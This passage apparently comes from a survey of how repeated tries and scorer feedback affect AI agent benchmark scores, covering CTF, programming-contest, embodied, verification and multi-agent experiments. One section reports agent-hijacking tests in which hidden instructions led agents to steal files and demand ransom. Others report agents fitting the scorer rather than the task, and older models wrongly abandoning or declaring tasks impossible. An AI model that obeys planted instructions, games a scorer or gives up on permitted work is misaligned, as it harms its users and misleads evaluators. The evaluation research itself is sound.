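The objection about computation was already prominent in 2024. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues compared elaborate coding agents with simple baselines. One baseline called the model again if its program failed the example tests supplied with the problem. The baselines were about as accurate as the agents and cost less, so an elaborate agent's high score could come largely from its extra tries.

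Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured both uses of compute in GPU hours so they could be compared. They gave an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, 12 fresh runs on each of 36 InterCode tasks. Each run had at most 20 rounds. In each round, the model acts once and the environment responds.

Of the 36 tasks, an average of 15.1 were unsolved after one run, 9.4 after four and 7.0 after ten. That gives a pass@1 of 58%, a pass@4 of 74% and a pass@10 of 81%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass@10 would have been above 99.9%, so the tasks differed greatly in difficulty.

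Lengthening the runs helped less, raising the share of tasks the agent solved from 48% with 10 rounds per run to 58% with 30. On two harder benchmarks, extra rounds barely changed the success rate, which stayed at around 3% on 200 tasks from a New York University competition and around 6% on Cybench. On InterCode, longer runs failed less often for lack of rounds, but more often because the agent stopped following the required output format.

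More rounds also allow more submissions, and the agent can check a flag during the run and learn whether it is right. This comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of extra work from the effect of extra answers. The extra answers probably contributed little, because at every setting only about one of the 36 tasks per run ended with the agent still submitting wrong flags.

Four runs of 20 rounds, which allow 80 rounds in total, raised success from 58% to 74%. As a rough comparison, when Wei and colleagues lengthened a single run from 20 to 80 rounds, they saw no further gain beyond 40. Short runs were also cheaper per round. Eight hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, cost less than $36 and was enough for 33 runs of 20 rounds but only 5 runs of 50, probably because the model has to process a longer conversation at each later step. For this model and these tasks, starting again was a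 better use of computation than continuing. A stronger model that gets stuck less often might make better use of a long run.

Wei and colleagues also tested a method between a fresh run and a second submission. After each failure, the model read the record of the run and wrote a short note on what to stop doing and what to try. The next run started from a clean environment with that note added to the instructions. After ten runs, 6.7 of the 36 tasks remained unsolved, against 7.0 with ordinary repetition. Wei and colleagues rate this as the most effective method within the eight-hour budget, where the best results were more than 40% above the 58% baseline in relative terms. But a difference of 0.3 tasks is small, and the two series began from different sets of runs.

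Their 95% intervals come from resampling the runs on each task while keeping the 36 tasks fixed, so they show how much the result might change if the same agent ran again on the same tasks. *Bank-World* resampled tasks instead, which shows how much the result might change with a different selection of tasks. With so few tasks, the second kind of uncertainty can easily be larger, so narrower intervals in one paper don't necessarily mean that it measured its agents better.

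Repeated runs require an environment that can be reset. An evaluator can always restore a sandbox, but a real-world attacker may not be able to reset the target. For example, an attacker can start over any number of times when cracking password hashes on their own computer, but not on a login page that locks the account after several failures. Wei and colleagues therefore use pass@1 for targets that can't be reset and pass@k for those that can. A pass@10 score on CTF tasks is of little use for predicting the success of an attack that the defender would notice on the first try.

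### The same attack, 25 times

Repeated tries can also raise the success rate of attacks on an agent. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website for an agent to read and carry out. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested such attacks on agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. CAISI's *Technical Blog* on the experiments, from January 2025, covers five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. When CAISI made each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The blog gives no interval for either figure.

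The tries were repetitions of the same attack, and the gain came from randomness in the agent's behaviour. As with the CTF tasks, results varied widely around the average, and some attacks failed in all 25 tries. An attack with a 10% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 25 tries about 93% of the time, so most of the attacks that never worked probably had less than a 10% chance per try.

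The relevant measure for the agent's owner is pass^25, the chance that the agent resists all 25 attempts. Resistance fell from 43% with one attempt to 20% with 25, so an evaluation that stops after one attempt makes the agent look about twice as safe as it would be against a persistent attacker.

The computation objection is weak here because the attacker resends the same text and the victim's agent does the extra work. A real attacker could be limited by the cost of each try, or by an owner who notices the first few failures. CAISI therefore applies the result to settings where repeated attacks are possible and cheap.

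### Fifty submissions or ten thousand

Programming contests differ in how they limit or penalize submissions. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, has six problems worth up to 100 points each, and contestants may submit at most 50 programs per problem. Problems consist of subtasks, and contestants keep their best score on each subtask across all submissions, so a wrong answer only uses up one of the 50 submissions. For this reason, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) calls submission strategy an essential factor in performance. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which is for university teams, each wrong submission on a problem that a team later solves adds 20 minutes to the team's time, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*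 (2026).

OpenAI entered a model named o1-ioi in the 2024 olympiad. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives its score under two limits:

| Model | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | 395.64 |

The threshold for a gold medal was about 360 points, so raising the limit from 50 submissions to 10,000 took o1-ioi from well short of gold to just above it. The limit also changes how far ahead the later model, o3, appears to be. With 50 submissions each, o3 leads by 183 points, but its lead shrinks to 34 if o1-ioi gets 10,000. These are single scores on six problems, without uncertainty intervals, but the 149-point difference between o1-ioi's two scores is large.

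The source of the 149-point gain is less clear. With a limit of 50, a system that has written thousands of programs must pick the most promising ones, and o1-ioi used a hand-designed strategy for its submissions. Picking well hardly matters when the limit is 10,000. We can't tell from the two scores alone whether the pool of programs was the same under both limits. If it was, the gain came from using the official scorer to select among the programs, which takes almost no extra computation. If the system wrote new programs to fill the larger allowance, the gain also reflects that extra work.

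A similar gap appears with far fewer tries. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) took the highest score from five submissions and found that models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro could reach medal level on olympiad problems, although their pass@1 was relatively low. A reader who saw only the medal results would overestimate how often a single answer from these models is correct.

The effect of computation is easier to see in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which tested its model on the 2025 olympiad in rounds. In each round, the model wrote 40 candidate programs for a subtask, and its instructions included the official verdicts on earlier submissions. With at most 50 rounds per subtask, or 2,000 programs, it scored 439.28 points. With up to 5,000 programs it could reach 507.66. The contest allows 50 submissions per problem, and problems in 2025 had between 2 and 12 subtasks, so a system that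 submitted once per round and used every round could exceed the human limit several times over. The gain of 68 points took up to two and a half times as many programs, and the model wrote the later ones after seeing verdicts on the earlier ones, so computation and feedback both contributed.

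## Experiments that vary what the agent is told after a wrong answer

To measure how much feedback contributes to a score, an experimenter must keep the tasks and the number of permitted tries fixed and change only what the agent learns from a failure. Few published experiments do this cleanly. Some change the scorer's message, while others withhold the output of the agent's own tools. Better feedback can also change how long the agent works, so a change in score may be partly due to the amount of computation.

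### A verdict and measurements, separately and together

*Inhabitant* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2026) varies two kinds of feedback independently, which is close to a clean design. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, moves a simulated human body around an apartment to do household tasks, such as putting a banana in the fridge. It writes instructions for a few seconds of movement, and the simulator carries them out. The agent then either keeps the result or tries again from the same starting point, as long as any of its 150 calls to the language model remain.

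After each try, the agent normally receives a verdict on whether the task's success rule is now satisfied, although it never sees the rule itself. It can also ask for measurements, such as the distance between a hand and the banana. Zhang and colleagues removed each kind of feedback in turn on 20 tasks, with one run per task:

| | With verdict | Without verdict |
|---|---|---|
| With measurements | 95% (19 tasks) | 85% (17 tasks) |
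| Without measurements | 85% (17 tasks) | 70% (14 tasks) |

Even in the 70% cell, the agent had some feedback. It saw pictures of every try and could read a list of where the objects were after the last movement it had kept.

Each task is worth five percentage points, and the agent solved 12 of the 20 tasks in all four conditions, so the differences in score come from only eight tasks. Going from full feedback to either 85% condition, the agent lost three tasks and gained one. If the feedback made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 63% of the time. Going from full feedback (95%) to none (70%), the agent lost five tasks and gained none, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The agent failed one task, which ends with lying down on a sofa, with full feedback but solved it with either kind alone. The experiment also can't show whether the two kinds of feedback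 overlap, because the verdict added 10 points with measurements and 15 without, a difference of one task.

Measurements had a clearer effect on the number of tries than on the success rate. The agent had the verdict in both cases, but it needed an average of 22.7 tries per task without measurements and 14.8 with them. The share of grasps that missed fell from 58% to 40%. Most of this extra precision didn't show up in the success rate because the agent could try again so often. Under a tight limit on tries, the same measurements might have made a bigger difference to the score.

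The agent made 47 model calls per task with full feedback, 54 without measurements and 60 without the verdict, so extra computation can't explain the higher scores with more feedback.

Feedback helps only if the agent can act on it. When Zhang and colleagues let the agent describe movements only in words, without specifying positions, it solved 20% of the tasks despite receiving all the feedback. How well an agent uses feedback also depends on the model. When Opus 5.5 missed a grasp and then revised its instructions for the position of a hand or the pose of the body, its next grasp succeeded 47% of the time. For two weaker models, GLM-5.3-Flash and gpt-6-luna, the figure was 24%, although they also requested measurements after most of their tries.

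### The verdict as a signal to stop

Zhang and colleagues also ran their full set of 75 tasks without the verdict but with the measurements. The number of solved tasks fell from 74 (98.7%) to 65 (86.7%). This is much stronger evidence than the 20-task comparison. Either nine tasks were solved only with the verdict and none only without it, or the counts were ten and one, depending on whether the one task that failed with the verdict also failed without it. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 1% of the time or less.

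With the verdict, the run ends as soon as the agent keeps a movement that satisfies the rule, but without it the agent has to decide when it has finished. In seven of the ten failures without the verdict, the agent declared the task done too early, and in the other three it used up its budget. So the verdict helped largely by keeping the agent from stopping too soon. The agent was still usually right when it declared a task done, since 65 of those 72 tasks were successes.

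In one failure, the agent carried a ball to its target by hand instead of kicking it as instructed. In another, it sat on the front edge of a chair, which didn't count as sitting under the hidden rule. A verdict would have exposed both mistakes, but only the first was clearly a failure to follow the instructions.

An older experiment separates the effect of being told when to stop from the ability to correct mistakes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their answers to reasoning questions. Accuracy rose when the experimenters used the true answer to end the revision as soon as the model was right, but generally fell when the model had no outside feedback and had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

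Telling a model which answers are wrong can raise its score even if its revisions are no better. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and when it revises, it corrects a quarter of its wrong answers and spoils a fifth of its right ones. If the experimenter stops it from revising right answers, it gains 10 and ends up with 70. If it revises everything, it gains 10 but loses 12, which leaves 58. The model is no better at spotting mistakes in the first case, because the experimenter spotted them for it. On multiple-choice questions, learning that an answer is wrong also lets the model rule out an option, so even a guesser would improve.

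An agent allowed several submissions can't replace a right answer with a wrong one, because its run ends as soon as it submits the right one. Someone who uses the agent without a scorer doesn't have this protection.

### A score that shows how close the answer is

A scorer can also report how far an answer is from being correct. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the source code of real programs and asked for an input that makes the program take a particular branch, meaning one outcome of a condition in the code. The input has to make the program reach the function that contains the condition, and then satisfy the condition. This is a simplified version of searching for security flaws, where a faulty line does no harm until an input makes the program run it.

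In one mode, the agent works from the source code alone and submits one final input for scoring. In the other, it can also run a verifier on candidate inputs. The verifier returns 2 if the input takes the correct branch, 1 if it reaches the function but not the branch, and otherwise a value based on how much of the known path the program followed. Seven models did the same 60 tasks in both modes, with one run per task, using the Claude Code harness.

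| | Without verifier | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the target function | 62.6% | 75.2% |
| Share of those runs that passed | 30.8% | 48.4% |
| Runs that passed overall | 19.3% | 36.4% |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it, which is 0.626 × 0.308 = 19.3% without the verifier and 0.752 × 0.484 = 36.4% with it. Both match the overall rates that Shi and colleagues report. The counts for individual models give the same rates, adding up to 81 passes in 420 runs without the verifier and 153 in 420 with it.

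The verifier raised the overall rate more by helping agents satisfy the condition than by helping them reach the function. If it had only helped them reach the function, the rate would have been 0.752 × 0.308, or 23.2%. If it had only helped them satisfy the condition, the rate would have been 0.626 × 0.484, or 30.3%. This split is approximate, because the extra runs that reached the function with the verifier's help may have been on harder tasks.

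All seven models solved more tasks with the verifier, but the size of the gain varied widely:

| Model | Solved without verifier | Solved with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 30 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 25 |
| Kimi-K3 | 15 | 21 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 9 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 21 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 5 | 21 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1 | 14 |

Without the verifier, Kimi-K3 solved three times as many tasks as its predecessor, Kimi-K2.6, but with the verifier the two models solved the same number. Qwen3.7-Max solved more tasks than Kimi-K2.6 without the verifier and fewer with it. Some of this could be luck, since each model had only one run per task in each mode. Still, the gap between the two Kimi models looks very different in the two columns.

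Unlike the average model, Kimi-K3 did worse at the first stage with the verifier, reaching the target function in 31 runs compared with 42 without it. It still solved more tasks with the verifier, because it satisfied the condition in 21 of those 31 runs, compared with 15 of the 42.

The effect of feedback also depends on the harness. With Claude Code, Kimi-K2.6 scored 8.3% without the verifier and 35.0% with it. With the Terminus 2 harness, its score only rose from 3.6% to 3.7%, although it queried the verifier more than 25 times in the median recorded run. With Kimi Code, it made only four queries in the median run and scored 16.7%. Whether an agent has access to feedback and how often it asks for it are therefore poor guides to how much it benefits.

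Shi and colleagues argue that the gap between the two modes measures only how well agents use feedback to correct their work, because nothing else differs. The verifier was the only difference in what the agents received, but it provides more than one kind of information. A score of 2 is a signal to stop, and a score of 1 shows that the input has reached the right function. Agents without the verifier sometimes stopped after a near miss they couldn't detect, and the runs that passed tended to be longer. A third mode that reported only pass or fail would have shown how much agents gain from also learning how close they were.

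### Feedback that reveals what the scorer wants

Itemised feedback can help an agent fix its work, but it can also help the agent find out what the task requires. *Trace2Skill* (Du and Pinckney, 2026) tested an agent on eight difficult tasks in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The agent could compile and simulate its code, and hidden tests decided whether the code passed. In half of the conditions, the agent could also request a report on its current code up to three times per run. The report gave a verdict, the number of tests passed, the stage at which the code failed and a short hint about what to look at next.

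Du and Pinckney combined this with a second change, in which other models read the records after each batch of runs and rewrote the agent's instructions for that task. The final tests were the same in every condition.

| Instructions | Runs per condition | Without reports | With reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 0% of runs, 0 of 8 tasks | 12.5% of runs, 2 of 8 tasks |
| Rewritten after each batch | 640 | 27.0% of runs, 3 of 8 tasks | 33.6% of runs, 6 of 8 tasks |

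The first row is weak evidence because Du and Pinckney chose these tasks because the agent had failed them, and it could have solved one or two in new runs by luck. The second row compares many more runs, but they cover only eight tasks, and the instructions developed differently in the two conditions.

Three tasks had no successes without reports and at least one with them. These tasks account for 47 of the successes with reports. Total successes across all eight tasks rose by only about 42, from 173 to 215, so the agent did slightly worse on the other five.

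Most of the 47 came from a task to assemble a small processor from existing parts. The agent passed in none of its 80 runs without reports and in 35 of 80 with them, and it used the reports in all 35. In the records Du and Pinckney describe, the code compiled and ran in the agent's own tests but failed to compile in the hidden tests. The agent changed which files it listed and how it included two shared header files until the report showed a pass. The rewritten instructions kept what it had learned, including a rule to compile one of those header files exactly once.

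On this task, much of the gain seems to come from learning how the scorer builds the code. The prompt named both header files and gave a compile command, so a more careful agent might have worked out the rest. Still, the agent could write a processor that ran in its own simulation and fail because of file handling. An evaluator who wants to measure circuit design could give clearer build instructions, which might raise the score as much as the reports did.

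On a second task, refining an existing decoder for wireless signals, the agent went from no successes to 11 in 80 runs. In many failed runs, the agent had relied on tests it wrote itself, some of which used different settings from the hidden tests. The reports showed the setting at which the code was failing. However, in two of the 11 successful runs the agent never asked for a report, so that information wasn't always necessary. The third task had a single success in 80 runs, which is too few to interpret.

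Feedback can also mislead the agent when the scorer's requirements are wrong. After their main runs, Zhang and colleagues corrected three success rules. One referred to a bowl by a name that no longer matched any object, so Opus 5.5 could not pass even though it had completed the task. Under another, an agent failed for kneeling and leaning forward to fetch a toy from under a table. Zhang and colleagues rescored the recorded final states under the corrected rules, but rescoring can't undo the effect of a wrong verdict on what the agent did next.

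### Withholding the results of the agent's own checks

Agents also learn from their own tests. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an agent can't see the results of those tests. In each of its 300 tasks, the agent has to write a checker, a program that scans source code for a particular kind of security flaw. To succeed, the checker must raise an alarm on the flawed version of a project, no longer raise that alarm on the repaired version, and pass further tests of quality. The agent normally compiles its checker, runs it and reads the output, but it never sees the final scorer.

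In one condition, the harness replaced the output of every compilation and scan with a neutral confirmation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate fell from 39.67% to 13.33%, and the share of checkers that compiled fell from 92.67% to 67.33%. Among those that compiled, the share that distinguished the flawed version from the repaired one fell from about 98% to 62%. Without the output, the agent made more coding errors and could not find out when a checker that compiled tested for the wrong thing.

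The agent averaged 73 tool calls per task when it saw the output and 72 when it didn't, so a difference in effort is unlikely to explain the gap. But He and colleagues warn that the gap doesn't measure the effect of feedback alone, because the results for the condition with output came from an earlier experiment. That experiment had a different limit on the length of the conversation and isolated the agent's tools and files differently.

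This experiment concerns a different kind of feedback from messages about wrong submissions, but it affects how to interpret them. An agent that can run its own good tests already has much of the information a scorer could give it, so the same verdict may be more useful on a benchmark where the agent can't test anything. Removing a tool the agent uses for testing therefore changes its feedback, even if the submission limit and messages stay the same.

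### Repairing an answer or starting again

Even when feedback helps, an agent may do better by spending the same computation on a fresh answer. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) tested this on short programs. A model wrote a program, ran it against tests, explained what had gone wrong and wrote a repaired version. The paper compared this with using the same amount of computation to write more programs from scratch. Repair often brought only modest gains, and in some cases none. Repair worked better when a stronger model or a human programmer wrote the explanation, so the quality of the explanation was one limit on repair.

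A higher score after feedback therefore does not show that the feedback helped more than a second fresh attempt would have. Suppose each fresh program has a 30% chance of passing, and a repair of a failed program has a 25% chance. One program and one repair succeed 47.5% of the time, which is more than the 30% for a single program but less than the 51% for two fresh programs. On real tasks, a fair test compares repairs with fresh programs on the tasks that the model failed the first time.

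Newer work suggests that models fail to correct some wrong answers even when the feedback is good. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer questions and then gave it feedback from a second model that could see the correct answers. The first model's accuracy improved over several rounds but levelled off below what it could have reached by using all the feedback.

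### Lessons carried into other tasks

In all these experiments, the agent uses the feedback on the same task that produced it. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether feedback also helps with new tasks. After a failed run, the agents record lessons as written memories, instructions or guidance in the harness, while the model itself stays the same. Each agent learned from tasks that its model had failed three times. Zhao and colleagues then froze the lessons and measured performance on separate tasks.

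In the basic version, the agent wasn't told whether it had succeeded and didn't know that it was learning only from failures. It often drew the wrong lesson. In one household task, it had to look at a statue under a lamp. It spent 20 of its 30 steps searching drawers, found the statue on the first shelf and never got it to the lamp, but recorded its exhaustive search as a successful method. Human reviewers checked lessons from the household benchmark written by an agent with written memories running on Qwen3.5-27B. In 41.3% of them, the agent had made this type of error, crediting a step that had contributed to the failure.

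Qwen3.5-27B did only a little better on new tasks when it learned from failures with feedback from the scorer than without it. Letting the agent return to the failed task and investigate for 10 more turns also helped only a little. Learning from successful runs helped more, but this comparison isn't entirely fair, because those runs came from easier tasks that the model had solved in all three preliminary runs.

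The feedback was often very detailed. In one customer service example, it listed the actions the agent should have taken, including the customer's new address and the numbers of the items to exchange. An agent with this message could copy most of the solution when it tried the same task again, but the details would be useless for another customer's request. Such feedback should therefore produce a large gain on a repeated task and a small gain on new ones.

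Even correct lessons can fail to help on new tasks. In another test without scorer feedback, Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had checked and found correct. This improved performance on the tasks that the lessons came from in all five combinations of model, method and benchmark, but in four of the five, performance on new tasks was no better than with no lessons. The lessons were tied to the details of the original task.

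### Which source of gain each comparison isolates

Of the five sources of gain described earlier, these experiments are most informative about the signal to stop and diagnosis. Removing the verdict from Zhang and colleagues' agent comes closest to isolating the signal to stop, since the agent could still try again and measure its results. Removing the measurements comes closest to isolating diagnosis. Only the comparison by Olausson and colleagues tests whether diagnosis works better than sampling another answer under the same total budget.

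None of the experiments compares giving the agent no feedback, telling it only that the answer is wrong, and giving it itemised feedback from the scorer, all under the same submission limit. How much scores on an ordinary agent benchmark improve from one setting to another is therefore still largely unmeasured.

| Comparison | What changed | Sources of gain involved |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, verdict | Verdict after each try | Mainly the signal to stop |
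| Zhang and colleagues, measurements | Measurements on request | Mainly diagnosis |
| Huang and colleagues | Use of the true answer to end revision | Signal to stop, plus elimination on multiple-choice questions |
| Shi and colleagues | Score showing distance from the target | Signal to stop, elimination, diagnosis and computation, all mixed |
| Du and Pinckney | Up to three reports on the hidden tests | Signal to stop and diagnosis, including of the scorer's requirements |
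| He and colleagues | Output of the agent's own tools | Diagnosis and signal to stop, with other run conditions also different |
| Olausson and colleagues | Repair or fresh programs at equal cost | Diagnosis against another draw |
| Zhao and colleagues | Scorer's feedback on earlier tasks | Only diagnosis that carries over to new tasks |

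## Records of benchmarks that allow several submissions

Some benchmarks allow every agent the same number of submissions and record the result of each. The records show how many submissions an agent used and which one succeeded, but they do not directly show what the agent would have done under a different limit.

### Success by submission in EvoLink-Bench

*EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long series of connected tasks, including office work with changing rules, programming and data analysis. An agent may submit up to three answers per task. After a rejection, it receives a score and written feedback, and it keeps its files for the next try. The feedback varies in detail. One agent received a reminder of the exact rule its code had broken, while another received only a request to follow the policy and finish the task correctly.

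The published submission counts cover two models, each running in five harnesses, with 4,875 runs per model:

| Outcome | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at submission 1 | 2,910 (59.69%) | 3,341 (68.53%) |
| Accepted at submission 2 | 238 (4.88%) | 215 (4.41%) |
| Accepted at submission 3 | 89 (1.83%) | 79 (1.62%) |
| Three submissions, none accepted | 912 (18.71%) | 716 (14.69%) |
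| One or two submissions, none accepted | 726 (14.89%) | 503 (10.32%) |
| Error or timeout | 0 | 21 (0.43%) |

The later submissions add 6.71 percentage points for DeepSeek and 6.03 for GLM. When the agent submitted again after a rejection, it eventually succeeded in 327 of 1,321 runs (24.75%) with DeepSeek and 294 of 1,064 (27.63%) with GLM. These rates exclude runs that ended after a single rejected answer, and the counts imply 644 such runs for DeepSeek and 449 for GLM. Including them, the agent recovered from 16.6% of first rejections with DeepSeek and 19.4% with GLM.

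The success rate fell steeply from one submission to the next. With DeepSeek, 59.7% of first submissions succeeded, compared with 18.0% of second and 8.9% of third submissions. With GLM, the rates were 68.5%, 20.2% and 9.9%. DeepSeek's rates are close to the 60%, 20% and 12% in the earlier example of an agent that learns nothing from its failures, so differences in task difficulty could explain most of the fall.

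The harness made a large difference to how much DeepSeek gained from its later submissions:

| Harness (975 runs each) | Accepted at submission 1 | Accepted within three | Ended unaccepted after one or two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 64.10% | 69.03% | 6.26% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 62.87% | 74.36% | 5.95% |
| Adaptive Auto-Harness | 59.59% | 66.77% | 10.15% |
| Prime Agent | 57.74% | 61.44% | 28.92% |
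| Hermes | 54.15% | 60.41% | 23.18% |

OpenCode leads on first submissions by 12 runs, which could easily be luck. DeepSeek Harness gains 11.49 points from later submissions and finishes 52 runs ahead, but that doesn't prove that it uses feedback better. Chen and colleagues point out that the harnesses retried different failed tasks and may have done different amounts of work on each try. The budgets were not equal, and there are no repeated runs from which to estimate the uncertainty.

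Individual runs show why a retry may or may not help. In one task, the agent had to write a script that reproduces a security flaw. In the OpenCode harness, it tested the script only with a setting that pointed Python to the project's code. The scorer ran the script without that setting, and the script crashed. Because the agent's own test kept passing, it didn't fix the problem, and all three submissions failed.

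In another run, the agent first submitted an empty response without having written the required report. After the rejection, it wrote the report and passed. This counts as a recovery, although the agent had no wrong answer to correct.

In a third run, the agent revised a short text-processing function and its submissions scored 0.4, then 0.275, then 1. EvoLink-Bench uses the last submission for the task score, so the agent would have scored lower by stopping after the second submission than by stopping after the first.

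### Retries against a threshold in OmicsBench

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) uses the best submission instead. The benchmark has 97 bioinformatics tasks, divided into 662 subtasks. The agent works through each task's subtasks one after another in a single long session. Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1. In "gated mode", an answer that scores below 0.7 goes back to the agent, which can submit up to three times per subtask.

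The default feedback tells the agent that its answer scored below the required threshold and asks it to review its approach. If the scorer can't grade the answer, the message gives the reason. The software can include the numerical score but doesn't by default.

Shaked and Nagisetty tested 14 combinations of model and harness. Agents reached the threshold on 15 to 24% of subtasks with their first submission and on 22 to 34% within three submissions, depending on the combination. These figures exclude 177 subtasks with a fixed set of answer options, where agents tended to guess. The first retry raised scores more than the second, as in EvoLink-Bench.

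The average scores cover all the subtasks. They ranged from 0.43 to 0.57 when agents had one submission and no feedback, and from 0.54 to 0.67 in gated mode. Every combination gained between 0.09 and 0.13. But feedback needn't account for all of that:

- The best of three imperfect answers will usually score higher than the first, even if the agent learns nothing between them.
- Before the next subtask, the harness restores the files that belonged to the best answer. Later subtasks can build on those files, so a successful retry may raise later scores too.

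Shaked and Nagisetty also worry that once an agent knows an answer has failed, it can search for one that passes instead of correcting its analysis. They therefore treat the gain as an upper bound on how much feedback helps agents recover. They suggest comparing it with the gain from retries without feedback, which would also show how much having three tries helps on its own.

### Submissions that agents leave unused

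An agent allowed three submissions doesn't always use all three. In EvoLink-Bench, the run ended without a second submission after about a third of DeepSeek's first rejections and 30% of GLM's. Chen and colleagues mention early termination and exhausted budgets as possible causes, but don't count them separately.

How often a run ends without an accepted answer while submissions remain seems to depend on both the harness and the model. In Prime Agent, this happened in 28.92% of DeepSeek's runs and 24.62% of GLM's. In Hermes, it happened in 23.18% of DeepSeek's runs but only 8.72% of GLM's. If the 644 DeepSeek runs that failed after one submission had continued and recovered at the same rate as the other failures, DeepSeek's overall success rate would have been about 3 percentage points higher. This estimate is probably too high, because an agent is more likely to run out of budget on a hard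 task.

Some agents also give up when there is no limit, as the UK AI Security Institute found when it reviewed 6,390 CTF transcripts. The harness told the agents to continue whenever they stopped calling tools, but three of the nine models still tended to abandon tasks after an initial effort. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or summarised their progress without doing any more work.

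To measure this, the institute had another language model label the messages from ten unsolved tasks. For three of the models, 20 to 60% of messages said that the task was unsolvable as given, asked for more information or told the user what to do. The newest model from each of the two developers almost never sent such messages. The institute did not validate the labels, and its data don't show whether a different prompt would have kept the older models working on the tasks.

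Newer models also called the submission tool less often, although they solved more tasks. In a sample of transcripts of failed attempts, the institute's researchers found that the two newest models made fewer improbable guesses than the others. A low number of submissions can therefore mean either that an agent is selective or that it has given up.

Even when an agent can submit any number of answers, each wrong one adds a message to the conversation and uses up tokens. The institute suspects that these messages, together with the repeated prompts to continue, lowered the performance of some models by filling up their context windows.

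### A reviewer that withholds answers

In some systems, several agents share a task and one of them decides when to submit. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) studied how this arrangement affects recovery from a wrong answer. One model played three roles: a planner broke down the problem, an executor worked out an answer and a reviewer criticised it. The team had six rounds, and its answer went to the scorer only if the reviewer approved it. After a wrong answer, all three agents saw the verdict and a hint, written by a model that could see the correct answer but was told not to reveal it.

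The comparison team also had three agents and six rounds, but all three agents received the same general instructions and had no roles. The team submitted its answer to the scorer when the third agent agreed.

Using the model gemma-4 on 1,600 competition mathematics problems, both teams got 80.2% of their first graded answers right. The team with roles got 316 first answers wrong and eventually solved 22.2% of those problems, while the team without roles eventually solved 60.9% of the problems it first got wrong. On the problems each team first got wrong, the reviewer in the team with roles approved an average of 1.27 submissions, while the team without roles made an average of 3.20.

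In 84 of the 316 failures, the reviewer approved nothing in six rounds. The team received no feedback from the scorer, and Yang and colleagues graded its answer once at the end. With Llama-3.3, the reviewer approved nothing in 205 of 276 failures. This was rare on a second benchmark of college science problems, at 3 of 118 with gemma-4.

One instruction told the reviewer not to approve an answer in the round after a rejection, but with gemma-4 this rule accounted for only 19% of the reviewer's refusals. More than half of the refusals came before the team had submitted anything. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent told to criticise will look for flaws.

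To test whether the refusals were holding the team back, they kept every role instruction and had the software submit the team's answer in every round, whatever the reviewer decided. They ran this with gemma-4 on 400 of the problems:

| Measure | Reviewer decides | Submission every round |
|---|---|---|
| First graded answer correct | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| Failures later solved | 18 of 91 (19.8%) | 57 of 93 (61.3%) |
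| Final accuracy | 81.8% | 91.0% |
| Verdicts per failure | 1.44 | 4.20 |

The team got 72 problems wrong at first under both rules. It recovered on 26 of them only with forced submission and on 2 only with the reviewer in charge. Such an uneven split is very unlikely to be due to chance, so submission policy made a large difference to recovery for this model and these problems. Yang and colleagues call the run exploratory because they planned it after seeing earlier results and ran it only once. The run also can't establish that a team with roles and forced submission is as good as a team without roles. On the problems that both teams got wrong at first, each recovered on seven where the other didn't, but a sample of 70 problems is too small to rule out a real difference.

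Extra submissions helped little when the agents got no feedback on them. In another condition, the team without roles submitted in almost every round but received neither verdicts nor hints. It recovered from only 5.1% of its failures, and in 84.5% of them it kept the same answer throughout. With verdicts and hints, it recovered from 60.9%, as reported above. No condition gave verdicts alone, so it is unclear how much of this rise came from the hints.

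### Comparing teams after the same number of verdicts

The team without roles might also have made better use of each verdict. To check this, Yang and colleagues took the problems that both teams first got wrong and cut off each run of the team without roles once it had received as many verdicts as the other team. Across three models and two benchmarks, the team with roles then recovered 0.9 percentage points more often (95% interval −1.4 to +3.3).

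This result is weaker than its narrow interval suggests. In 507 of the 998 pairs, the team with roles had received only one verdict, so the other team's run stopped at its first wrong answer and the two teams tied automatically. In the remaining 491 pairs, the difference is 1.8 points, with an interval from −2.9 to +6.5.

The result also depends on how answers are scored. The software graded the last answer a team had submitted, even if the team had since switched to a correct one. When Yang and colleagues adjusted for this, the lead of the team with roles grew to 2.9 points (interval 0.4 to 5.4). They conclude that the comparison can't establish that the teams use feedback equally well, or how much of the recovery gap comes from the number of submissions.

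### Whether agents check less when they can retry

An agent's first-submission rate on a benchmark with a limit of three may differ from the score it would get with a limit of one, because an agent that knows it can retry may check its first answer less carefully or save some of its budget for later. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash had a first-submission rate of 59.69% in EvoLink-Bench, but it might score differently if it were allowed only one submission.

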